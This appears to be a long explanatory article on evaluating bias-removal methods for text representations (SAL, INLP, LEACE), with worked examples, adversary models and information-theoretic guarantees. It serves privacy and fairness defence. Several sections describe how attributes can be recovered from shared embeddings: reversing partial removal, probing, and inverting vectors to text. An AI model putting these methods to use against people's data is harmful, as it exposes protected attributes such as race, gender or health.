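# Checks before deploying a bias-removal method: likely adversaries, acceptable accuracy loss, and transfer across tasks and languages

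## What bias removal does to a representation

A language model turns each text it reads into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the later steps of a system use those numbers instead of the words. The numbers usually contain more information than the system needs. For example, the representation of a professional biography contains clues to the person's gender as well as their profession, so the predictions of a recruiting tool built on it can depend on gender. Bias-removal methods, also called debiasing or concept erasure, change representations so that a protected attribute, such as gender or race, becomes harder or impossible to predict from them.

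In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) presented one such method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). In their ethics statement, they discourage practitioners from treating SAL or similar methods as a ready-made solution for deployed systems. They ask practitioners to consider what type of adversary to expect, how large a drop in performance the system can tolerate, and how universal the method is. An adversary here is any person or program that recovers the attribute after removal, intentionally or not. Universality means whether a result from one task or language holds for another, and the researchers had tested only English.

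The advice is three sentences long and includes no procedure, but other researchers have given similar warnings. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already told users of their own method to expect "no magic guarantees" and to do their own verification. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, repeated the warning for a multilingual successor to SAL, writing that nobody should treat it as a "superficial fix" and that responsible deployment needs ongoing validation.

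### From a biography to a predicted profession

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses a made-up biography to show where bias removal applies. The first sentence identifies Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The rest describes her graduation from Lehigh University in 1998 and her years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The system receives only the rest and has to predict "nurse".

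An encoder first turns the text into numbers. BERT, a Google language model used in many experiments in this field, produces 768 numbers for the biography. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict the profession. In its simplest form, it has 768 weights for each profession, multiplies them by the 768 numbers, adds up the products and picks the profession with the highest total. Although the system's task doesn't include identifying Nancy's gender, "she" and "Nancy" shift the numbers. If most nurses in the training data are women, the classifier predicts better by giving weight to that shift.

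After De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from texts, classifiers could still often identify gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that saw only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Remaining words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would leave little of the text, so researchers tried to remove the information from the representation instead.

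Ravfogel and colleagues describe the usual place for the repair. Write the original system as f(x) = W·enc(x), where enc is the encoder and W holds the weights of the last layer. They train this system for the main task (here, predicting the profession), freeze the encoder, and learn a function g that takes the protected attribute out of the encoder's output. They then retrain the last layer alone on the cleaned vectors, which gives

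f′(x) = W′·g(enc(x)).

BERT therefore processes Nancy's biography exactly as before. Its 768 output numbers then pass through g, and the new last layer receives only the result.

### Spectral attribute removal step by step

SAL is one way to find g. It needs texts whose attribute values are known. Each text has a representation x and an attribute z, for instance +1 for one group and −1 for the other. SAL first subtracts the averages so that x and z both centre on zero. The procedure then has four steps.

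1. Compute the cross-covariance of representations and attribute, Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢzᵢᵀ. Each entry measures how far one coordinate of the representation rises and falls with the attribute.
2. Take the singular value decomposition, Ω = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another in the space of representations. They come in order of how strongly the representations vary with the attribute along them, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the strengths.
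3. Choose a number k and drop the first k columns of U. Shao and colleagues set a threshold α and take the smallest k for which the largest singular value is more than α times the (k+1)th.
4. Project every representation onto the directions that remain. With Ū for the columns kept, the cleaned vector is ŪŪᵀx.

The cleaned vector has as many coordinates as the original and is the nearest vector to the original that has no component along the dropped directions. SAL drops the strong directions and keeps the weak ones, the reverse of most uses of singular value decomposition. The "gold" in the paper's title refers to these weak directions.

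Four points in two dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Group z | Representation x | Product x·z | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |

The averages are already zero, so the cross-covariance is the mean of the four products, (2, 0). It decomposes into a strength of 2 along the direction (1, 0). Dropping that direction sets the first coordinate of every point to zero. Each group then has one point at (0, 1) and one at (0, −1), so no classifier can tell the groups apart better than chance.

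The effect of removal on accuracy depends on the main task. If the task is to predict whether the second coordinate is positive, accuracy stays the same because removal doesn't change that coordinate. Predicting whether the first coordinate is positive becomes impossible, because all four points now have the same first coordinate. Most real tasks fall between these two cases, and they lose accuracy because they depend partly on the information that was removed.

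Before removal, a linear regression in the example predicts the group perfectly by halving the first coordinate. Afterwards, its best prediction is zero for every point, with an average squared error of 1, the variance of z. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves a general guarantee for any attribute expressed as one number. Once the covariance direction is removed, a linear regression on the representation can predict the attribute no better than a constant can. In the example, the groups also become identical in every other respect, but only because of the four points chosen. On real data, a classifier with curved boundaries can often still predict the attribute.

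In practice, removing one direction may not be enough, a problem that the toy case does not show. When Shao and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier still had perfect accuracy after they dropped one direction, but only 50.2% after they dropped two. This is probably because of how gender was coded. If gender occupies two columns, one per group, and the data has not been centred, the strongest direction mostly reflects the average that both groups share, and the difference between them appears only in the next direction. Removing only the first direction (k = 1) from such data may therefore leave almost all the gender information in place.

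Retraining the last layer also matters for accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that a profession classifier trained on the original vectors became less accurate when they gave it the cleaned ones. For services that cannot retrain, they tried a blend, λŪŪᵀx + (1−λ)x, which removes only part of the attribute. In the four-point example, λ = 0.9 shrinks the first coordinate from 2 to 0.2, and anyone who knows λ can recover the attribute by multiplying by ten. They acknowledge that an adversary can attack the blend and suggest it for cases without malicious intent.

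SAL is fast and needs relatively few attribute labels. On the biographies with BERT, it found its projection in 0.35 seconds, while the method of Ravfogel and colleagues took 35 minutes on the same processor. In a test on tweets, Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 examples but gave SAL race labels for only 5,000 of them. When SAL removed two directions, sentiment accuracy fell by at most one point, and most of the reduction in bias remained. Needing fewer attribute labels is an advantage because they are themselves sensitive data.

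### Where the other methods come from

The idea of deleting a direction began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular embedding trained on Google News. The vector arithmetic that completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They took ten word pairs, such as she–he and mother–father, and found the main direction shared by the differences within each pair. They then subtracted that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that every neutral word was equally far from both members. They credit Schmidt with independently proposing to remove gender from the embedding entirely, but they wanted to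 keep it in words that are gendered by definition.

Removing directions learned from data worked better than removing directions chosen by hand. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions based on the same word pairs, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender association with 80.7% accuracy. When they removed ten learned directions instead, accuracy dropped to 54.4%. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction that classifier uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. They ran 35 rounds on word embeddings and 300 on BERT representations of biographies. So many rounds may be unnecessary, since *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection based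 on the groups' averages.

INLP and SAL clean the encoder's output without changing the encoder, whereas adversarial training changes the encoder itself. It trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation while training the encoder to make those predictions fail, so the deployer needs access to the model and the means to train it. Kernel methods extend removal to nonlinear relationships by in effect using a much larger set of features, such as squares and products of the original coordinates. Shao and colleagues built a kernel version of SAL. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, go further and train a series of small encoders to push a kernel-based measure of dependence on the attribute towards zero.

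Two other families of methods are closer to current work on large language models. Autoencoder methods train a network to split a representation into separate features and rebuild it from them. To remove an attribute, they switch off the features that track it before rebuilding. Methods in the second family edit the vectors that pass between a model's layers while it produces text, which suits chat systems that have no separate classifier at the end.

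### Measuring the result

To test whether removal worked, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the representations. The probe has to be newly trained, because an encoder can learn to defeat one particular adversary and still retain some of the information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder for tweets against an adversary until the adversary's accuracy at guessing the writer's race was 49%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design on its output. The new network reached 56%, which showed that some information about race remained.

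Leakage is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common attribute value. If 90% of the texts come from one group, a probe with 90% accuracy shows no leakage. Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Their probe identified race with 84.7% accuracy on data split evenly between two groups, a leakage of 34.7 points. (They use "leakage" for the raw accuracy, before subtracting the 50% baseline.) Any single probe gives a lower bound on leakage, since another probe might be more accurate. Akbari and colleagues therefore train several nonlinear probes and report the most accurate.

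Main-task accuracy is the share of test cases in which the system gets the answer it exists to give, such as the right profession. It says nothing about who bears the errors. For that, most of this literature uses the TPR gap, the difference between groups in the true positive rate. For a profession y and a gender g,

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted profession is y, given that the person has gender g and profession y),

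and the gap is the rate for one gender minus the rate for the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a telling case. Their simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those whom the classifier recognised as surgeons, so a recruiter who relied on it would start with a pool even more male than the profession.

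Researchers combine the gaps for all professions into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring keeps gaps that favour men from cancelling gaps that favour women, and it gives large gaps extra weight. The average weights every profession equally, however few people are in it. Dropping two directions with SAL reduced this figure for BERT representations from 0.21 to 0.09 and lowered accuracy by two points.

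Leakage is measured on the representation and the TPR gap on the decisions, so either can be large while the other is small. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even in professions with little or no gap. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that hiding an attribute from a classifier does not in general ensure equal true positive rates, although leakage and the gap fell together in their experiments. A deployer therefore has to measure the gap directly to check for equal treatment, and leakage to check for secrecy.

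### The two standard test sets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of English text, and Akbari and colleagues were still using both in 2026.

The surgeon figures come from Bias in Bios. To build it, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The main task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence. The protected attribute is gender, which they inferred from the pronouns. They note that this forces everyone into two categories, and that people with online biographies differ from the overall workforce.

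The other collection consists of tweets, and its labels are less direct. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, gathered 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They matched each location to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people and averaged the racial make-up of those areas for each user, which they describe as a "rough proxy" for the author's demographics. They then trained a statistical model on which words go with which neighbourhoods and used it to score every message by its wording as well as its author's location. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used dialect as a stand-in for race. For the main task, they used emojis to label tweets as positive or negative in sentiment, then deleted the emojis.

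Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak African-American English and that some of its speakers are not African American. A method that does well on these tweets has hidden a dialect, but the data cannot show whether it would hide the race of a Black author who writes standard English. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, because the labels depend so heavily on the tweets' language that they are unusually easy to predict from it.

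Unlike the biographies, the tweets let researchers control how strongly the attribute is correlated with the task. Researchers keep the two sentiments and the two dialects equal in number overall but vary the mix of dialects within each sentiment. At a ratio of 0.5, each sentiment has equal numbers of tweets in both dialects. At 0.8, African-American English makes up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, so a classifier can score well by detecting dialect instead of sentiment. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the TPR gap before any removal rose from 0.14 at the even split to 0.40 at the most uneven one.

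## Deciding who might recover the attribute

Shao and colleagues advise deployers to consider first which adversary they expect, and that depends on why they want to remove the attribute. Two deployers could use the same projection for different purposes. A recruiting firm may want its classifier to treat men and women alike. A hospital that passes vectors to a software supplier may want to keep the supplier from learning patients' race.

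### Fairness and privacy as purposes

If the purpose is fairness, the harm comes from decisions. It matters little that someone could work out from 768 numbers that Nancy Lee is a woman, provided the system recognises her profession as readily as that of a man with the same record. The firm may well know her gender already, since it needs to know who belongs to which group to compute a TPR gap. The adversary here is the classifier, which isn't trained to find out gender but learns to give weight to it whenever that improves accuracy.

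If the purpose is privacy, the harm occurs as soon as someone learns the attribute, whether or not a decision follows. The method therefore has to withstand the most capable person who holds the vectors. The deployer cannot recall vectors that others have copied, and a recipient who fails to read the attribute today can try a better probe next year.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) covers both fairness and privacy. It notes that fair outcomes do not require complete erasure, and it describes a separate application in which a distributor shares representations with customers while protecting the gender or race of the people behind the data. It defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the cleaned vector and the attribute, meaning that knowing one does not reduce uncertainty about the other. Relaxed erasure leaves a small amount of mutual information,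 which may be acceptable for fairness if the classifier does not use it, so a fairness project that insists on perfect erasure may lose accuracy unnecessarily. For privacy, the recipient could exploit any information that remains.

### Four cases, from weakest to strongest

The table sets out four adversaries. "Labels" means examples for which the adversary already knows the protected attribute.

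| Adversary | Access | Labels | Models and retraining | What removal must guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed in-house classifier | Cleaned vectors, inside the system | None | One known model that nobody retrains | The decisions of this model meet the fairness target |
| 2. Colleagues who retrain for accuracy | Cleaned vectors and main-task labels | None needed | Any model the team may adopt, retrained repeatedly | No model of the permitted kinds can pick up the attribute |
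| 3. Outside recipient | Copies of the cleaned vectors | Some | Any model, with unlimited attempts | No model the recipient could train predicts the attribute better than guessing |
| 4. Recipient with the text or the encoder | Vectors plus the original text, or the ability to embed new texts | As many as the recipient can collect | Any model, including a large language model | With the text, no change to the vectors is enough. With the encoder, the vectors must also resist reconstruction of the text |

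### Classifiers inside the organisation

A fixed classifier is the easiest adversary to handle because the deployer can run the finished system on test biographies and compare its decisions for men and women. The vectors may still contain plenty of information about gender, but it doesn't affect those decisions if it lies in directions to which the classifier gives no weight. Updating the model can change those weights, so the test results hold only until somebody does.

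Colleagues who retrain the classifier may have no interest in gender and no gender labels, but they do have profession labels. If most nurses in their data are women, the classifier will learn to use any remaining trace of gender to predict who is a nurse, even if nobody intends it. Removal therefore has to work against every model the team might train, a requirement known as guardedness against a family of classifiers. If the team can replace a linear classifier with a neural network, protection against linear classifiers is too weak.

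A team that uses only linear classifiers still needs to consider how many classes each classifier can predict. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied whether the predictions of a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can reveal the attribute. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions reveal no more than the guarantee allows when there are two classes.

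Suppose the data contains equal numbers of men and women, and a linear classifier answers "yes" for 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Someone who guesses "man" at every yes and "woman" at every no will be right 55% of the time. Because the classifier applies a linear rule to the vector, a linear probe could use the same rule and also score 55%. If no linear probe can score above 51% after removal, the two rates of "yes" can differ by at most two points. This bound does not cover the TPR gap, which compares only the real members of a class.

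The protection can fail when a classifier has more than two possible answers. For example, four equal clusters of points might sit at the corners of a square, with men at two opposite corners and women at the other two. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, predicts gender no better than chance because the two groups have the same average. But a linear classifier with four possible answers can assign a different answer to each corner, so anyone who sees the answer knows the gender.

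Ravfogel and colleagues found that a classifier's answers can reveal gender even after they applied a linear removal method to BERT vectors of real biographies. When they deliberately trained classifiers to leak gender, those with four to eight possible answers recovered almost all the information about it. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two professions leaked far less, on average over 15 randomly chosen pairs. The experiment with four to eight answers used only classifiers built to leak, so it doesn't show how much a recruiting tool with 28 professions would leak by accident. A team with such a tool should measure how much its decisions reveal about gender after each retraining, even if a linear probe finds nothing in the vectors.

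### Partial removal and how to reverse it

Retraining also determines whether partial removal is safe. To see what the blend from Shao and colleagues, λŪŪᵀx + (1−λ)x, does to a vector, split the vector into x = r + d, where r is the part in the directions that SAL keeps and d is the part in the directions it drops. Full removal returns r alone. The blend returns

λr + (1−λ)(r + d) = r + (1−λ)d.

If a method removes a fraction λ of a vector's component along certain directions, and λ is below 1, someone who knows λ and those directions can recover the original vector exactly by multiplying what remains of that component by 1/(1−λ). For 90% removal, they would multiply by ten. Only full removal prevents this, because it sets the component to zero.

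In the four-point example, the blend does reduce the difference in scores between groups, as long as the classifier stays frozen. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.5 × (first coordinate) + (second coordinate). The point (2, 1) from one group scores 2 and the point (−2, 1) from the other scores 0, although they differ only in the coordinate that identifies the group. After 90% removal, the points are (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1), which score 1.1 and 0.9, so the difference falls from 2 to 0.2.

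Now suppose a colleague retrains it on the blended vectors, using data in which group membership helps predict the answer. If training raises the first weight from 0.5 to 5, the scores return to 2 and 0. The colleague doesn't need to know λ, or even that anyone applied removal. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which may prevent a full recovery, but a deployer has no reason to rely on that.

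An outside recipient with labelled examples can deliberately reverse the blend. If SAL removed every direction that varies with the attribute, the cross-covariance between the blended vectors and the attribute is the original cross-covariance multiplied by 1−λ. With λ = 0.9, it keeps the same direction at a tenth of the strength, so the recipient could find that direction again by running the first two steps of SAL on the blended vectors.

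Shao and colleagues tested the blend on the biographies with classifiers trained on the original vectors. Accuracy fell for both gender and profession as λ rose. But the classifiers had not been retrained on the blended vectors, and a probe that was could predict gender more accurately. Shao and colleagues mention good intentions as grounds for using the blend, but these are not enough, because a well-meaning colleague who retrains a classifier can undo the blend as thoroughly as an attacker can.

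A related defence for stored vectors multiplies whole vectors by a secret factor. It has a similar weakness, because rescaling each vector to a standard length cancels the factor (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026).

### Recipients of shared vectors

Organisations often store vector representations of texts, usually called embeddings, in search databases. They may pass these vectors to analysts or suppliers who aren't allowed to read the texts. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in a hospital setting, where a recipient without access to patients' notes might train a probe on vectors computed from them. They argue that the recipient could plausibly have labels to train the probe, because hospitals routinely record demographic details. A recipient could also get labels through partial disclosure or by linking the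 vectors to other data.

Their system was a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, that they trained to summarise hospital stays. They examined two vectors that the system might store for each patient: the model's internal state at the last token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) of the input, and the average of its states over the whole input, a common choice for search. A linear probe predicted the patient's recorded gender from the average vector with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

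They then trained the model to hide gender in the last-token vector. The probe's accuracy on that vector fell from 76.9% to 70.0%, still well above chance, but remained at 99.5% on the average vector. The dataset included only notes with a "Sex" section, so the input may often have stated the gender outright. So for gender, the experiment mostly shows how well averaging preserves information stated plainly in the text.

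Race was harder to infer. With five equally common categories, guessing is right 20% of the time, and the linear probe on the average vector was right about 32% of the time. After training against race, accuracy on the last-token vector was 20.3%, close to guessing, but accuracy on the average vector was still about 32%. A hospital that tested the last-token vector but shared the average one would have good test results for a vector no recipient sees. When Liu and colleagues applied the training to the average vector instead, the lowest validation accuracy they reached was 30.8%. The deployer therefore has to identify and test the exact vector that leaves the system.

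A recipient may be able to recover the attribute without labels. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assumed an attacker who holds a large collection of vectors, doesn't know which encoder produced them, and cannot query it. They trained a network to translate the vectors into those of a known encoder without any matching pairs. The attacker can then use the known encoder to embed a list of possible attributes, such as disease names, and see which lie closest to each translated vector.

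With ten guesses per medical record, chosen from 2,673 disease descriptions, at least one guess was correct for 9% to 90% of the records, depending on the pair of encoders. The highest figures came from encoders whose vectors were nearly compatible without translation. For some pairs, text reconstructed from the vectors revealed information about up to 80% of 50 sampled emails, as judged by a language model.

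Jha and colleagues did not test gender or race, so their figures are weak evidence of how well the attack would recover those attributes. Their results do show that it is not safe to assume an adversary will fail without labels or knowledge of the encoder. The attack needs many vectors, however. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown encoder worked almost as well as a million, while 10,000 gave much poorer translations. Limiting how many vectors one recipient can collect may therefore help.

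Protecting only against linear classifiers is not enough when the vectors go to an outside recipient, because nobody can stop the recipient from training a nonlinear one. Shao and colleagues note that removal methods in general protect only against particular classes of classifier. Removal may still benefit a deployer who shares vectors, because it makes the attack harder, but the deployer also needs access limits and contractual restrictions.

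### Recipients who have the text or the encoder

Suppose the recruiting service sends a client Nancy's biography together with its cleaned vector. The client can ignore the vector and read the biography. Because removal changed the encoder's output but not the text, the client can also run another encoder on the biography and train a new probe on the result.

Mutual information makes the point precisely. Let A be the attribute, X the text and Z the cleaned vector. Because the service computes Z from X alone,

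I(A; X, Z) = I(A; X).

Someone who has the text learns nothing more about the attribute from the vector, however much the vector contains. Better removal reduces I(A; Z) but doesn't change either side of the equation.

Inferring attributes from text now takes little effort. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attack in which the adversary inserts a person's writing into a prompt and asks an existing language model for attributes such as age, gender or location. This requires no labels or training. *GraphProfiler* (2026) links clues from a user's whole history of posts to infer up to eight attributes, including age, income and relationship status.

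Editing a text doesn't reliably prevent someone from inferring the attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that were written by language models, then anonymised and edited to replace gendered wording. Classifiers still predicted gender with a mean accuracy of 82.5% for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini's, but they detected only weak signs of ethnicity.

High accuracy can also exaggerate the danger. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a language model guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of the people were White, so the leakage was zero relative to always guessing White. The model recognised 96% of the White people and did no better than chance on any other group.

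Text a system generates can also reveal attributes. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the generated hospital summaries, it identified race with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, although fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial or ethnic group. A classifier trained on the human-written summaries reached 29.8%. The clues were already in what clinicians wrote, so a supplier who receives the summaries has those clues even if race is removed from the vectors.

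A recipient who can query the encoder but lacks the text is nearly as well placed to recover the attribute as one who has the text. They can embed public biographies of people whose gender is known, producing as many labelled examples as the query limit allows. If the service returns cleaned vectors, they can use these examples to learn any trace of the attribute that remains after removal.

Being able to query the encoder also helps an attacker reconstruct the text itself. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one network to make a first guess at the text behind a vector. The attacker embeds that guess with the same encoder, and a second network uses the difference between the two vectors to revise the guess, for up to five rounds. For a current OpenAI embedding model, the attack rebuilt 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general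 ones word for word, ignoring capital letters. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which is within reach of many organisations.

The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health-related ones often followed repetitive patterns, so the rates may be lower for clinical notes or full biographies. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure whether personal attributes could be recovered, and they attacked vectors that had not gone through bias removal. Still, a projection that deletes one or two directions out of several hundred leaves most of the vector unchanged, so it would be unwise to expect it to prevent reconstruction. Keeping the encoder's name secret is not a safe defense either, because *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) presents a method for identifying the encoder behind a search system through its public interface.

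Withholding the text and restricting queries may therefore protect privacy more than a better projection would. Removal can still be useful for fairness when the text is available. For example, a recruiter can keep Nancy's biography on file and use a classifier that receives only her cleaned vector, provided that no other part of the decision relies on the biography.

### Questions to answer in writing

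The deployer should decide which adversary to defend against before choosing a method, because the same vectors can be acceptable in one setting and unsafe in another. For example, a recruiting firm that keeps its vectors in-house, retrains every quarter and permits only linear classifiers faces the second case in the table. If it later sells the same vectors to a job board, it faces the third. If the job board also receives the biographies, removing gender from the vectors can no longer keep it private. When the deployer is unsure, it is safer to assume the stronger adversary.

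1. Is the purpose fairer decisions, privacy, or both? If both, which people must not learn the attribute?
2. Exactly which vector does the system store or share, and from which layer and averaging method does it come?
3. Who can train a model on the vectors, how often, and which kinds of model may they use?
4. Who holds labels for the attribute, or could obtain them from records, public profiles or linked data?
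5. Does any recipient also have the original text, or a summary or other output based on it?
6. Can any recipient query the encoder or the removal step, and how many vectors can one recipient collect?
7. Is removal full or partial, and do copies of the original vectors remain in backups or with earlier recipients?
8. Who must be told when one of these answers changes, and who can stop the sharing?

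## What linear removal protects against

A deployer who knows which adversary to expect can check whether a removal method's guarantee covers it. SAL, INLP and most other methods that delete directions guarantee protection only against linear classifiers, which separate groups with a flat boundary.

### Information that a family of classifiers can extract

Shannon's information theory cannot express such a guarantee, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted. In Shannon's terms, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore defines a measure, V-information,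 that depends on which predictors the observer can use.

Let V be a family of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. Let X be the representation and Z the protected attribute. The V-information from X to Z is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

Both terms on the right are average penalties. If a classifier gives the true group a probability of q, its penalty is −log₂ q bits. The penalty is zero if the classifier is certain and correct, 1 bit if it gives the true group a probability of one half, and much larger if it is confident and wrong.

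- H_V(Z) is the lowest average penalty that a classifier in V can reach without seeing the representation. With two equally common groups, this is 1 bit.
- H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average penalty that a classifier in V can reach when it does see the representation.

V-information is the number of bits by which the representation lowers the prediction penalty for a family of classifiers, V. Suppose V is the set of logistic regressions, and guessing fifty-fifty has a penalty of 1 bit. If the best logistic regression gives the true group a probability of 90% for every text, its penalty is 0.15 bits and the V-information is 0.85 bits. If no logistic regression can improve on fifty-fifty, the V-information is zero. When V contains every possible classifier, V-information is the same as mutual information.

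Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use this measure to define guardedness. A removal function h guards the representation to within ε if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε.

Calling a representation "guarded" therefore means little unless we specify the family of classifiers it is guarded against and the value of ε. Researchers also use the word for conditions of different strength. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, distinguish equal group averages in a sample, the failure of one probe, the failure of every linear classifier, and statistical independence, which defeats all classifiers.

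### Why equal averages stop linear prediction

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear predictors gain nothing from a representation exactly when every group has the same average vector. With two groups, the averages are equal exactly when the cross-covariance computed by SAL is zero. The result holds for the penalty above, squared error and any other convex penalty. A penalty is convex if replacing several predictions with their average never raises the average penalty.

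A linear predictor gives each text a score, w·x + b. If men and women have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, c. Replacing every individual score with c does not raise the average penalty for either group, because the penalty is convex. The linear predictor was therefore no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a predictor can do better than a constant by making its score increase slightly along the direction of the difference.

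Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the representation. Reading from the right, Σ^−½ rescales the centred vector so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. P then picks out the part of the vector that lies along the direction covarying with the attribute. Finally, Σ^½ returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it.

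A two-dimensional representation shows how the methods differ. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women. Let z be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let s measure seniority, with average 0, variance 1 and no relation to gender. The representation is (z + s, s), so its first coordinate mixes gender and seniority.

| Method | Cleaned vector | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| SAL, one direction | (0, s) | 2 |
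| LEACE | (s, s) | 1 |
| INLP, after one round | (s + z/2, s + z/2) | 0.5 |
| INLP, after two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |

SAL and LEACE both remove gender and keep seniority. A newly trained linear classifier can use seniority equally well after either method, so LEACE's smaller change mainly helps classifiers that aren't retrained. INLP does worse here. Its probe, a least-squares fit in this example, predicts z exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so INLP deletes that direction. This leaves half of z in each coordinate. The second round removes both the rest of z and seniority.

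Jin and colleagues use nearly the same construction to show that the number of rounds needed depends on the coordinates as well as the attribute. One round would have been enough if seniority had not been mixed into the first coordinate. So the 300 rounds that INLP ran on BERT representations of biographies are not evidence that gender occupies 300 dimensions.

### Four biographies with nothing to remove

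Groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each biography has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the biography mentions surgery and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is coded the same way for research. In this invented data, men's biographies mention both topics or neither, women's mention exactly one, and the four combinations, which form the corners of a square, are equally common.

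| Biography mentions | Representation x | Gender z | Product x·z | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery and research | (1, 1) | Man, +1 | (1, 1) | Academic surgeon |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | Man, +1 | (−1, −1) | Teacher |
| Surgery only | (1, −1) | Woman, −1 | (−1, 1) | Surgeon |
| Research only | (−1, 1) | Woman, −1 | (1, −1) | Professor |

The four products add up to (0, 0), so the cross-covariance is zero, and SAL and LEACE return the vectors unchanged. No logistic regression can get its average penalty below 1 bit, so the V-information for logistic regressions is zero. But multiplying the two coordinates always gives z, so the mutual information between the representation and gender is 1 bit.

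Even a linear rule can be more accurate than guessing on these points. The rule "man if the two coordinates add up to more than 1" is right for three of the four biographies and wrong only for the teacher. It doesn't lower the average penalty, because the penalty for that one error is large. For a logistic regression with that boundary and weights of 1, the penalty is 0.45 bits for each correct answer and 4.4 bits for the teacher, an average of 1.44 bits. Training would therefore push its weights towards zero and its predictions towards fifty-fifty. A deployer who tests with an ordinary logistic regression would see chance performance and miss a linear rule with 75% accuracy.

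Rankings can fail in the same way. If a recruiter ranks these people by the sum of the two coordinates, men score 2 or −2 and women score 0. Both genders have the same average score, but a shortlist of the top quarter contains only men.

### Classifiers with two answers

The vector usually goes into a classifier, and other people see only the classifier's answers. If no classifier of any kind can predict gender from the vector, the answers cannot reveal it either, because processing data never increases mutual information. Processing can, however, increase V-information. As Xu and colleagues point out, decrypting a message creates information for a reader who could not have decrypted it. A main-task classifier could in principle make gender predictable from its answers in the same way, even when the representation it receives is guarded.

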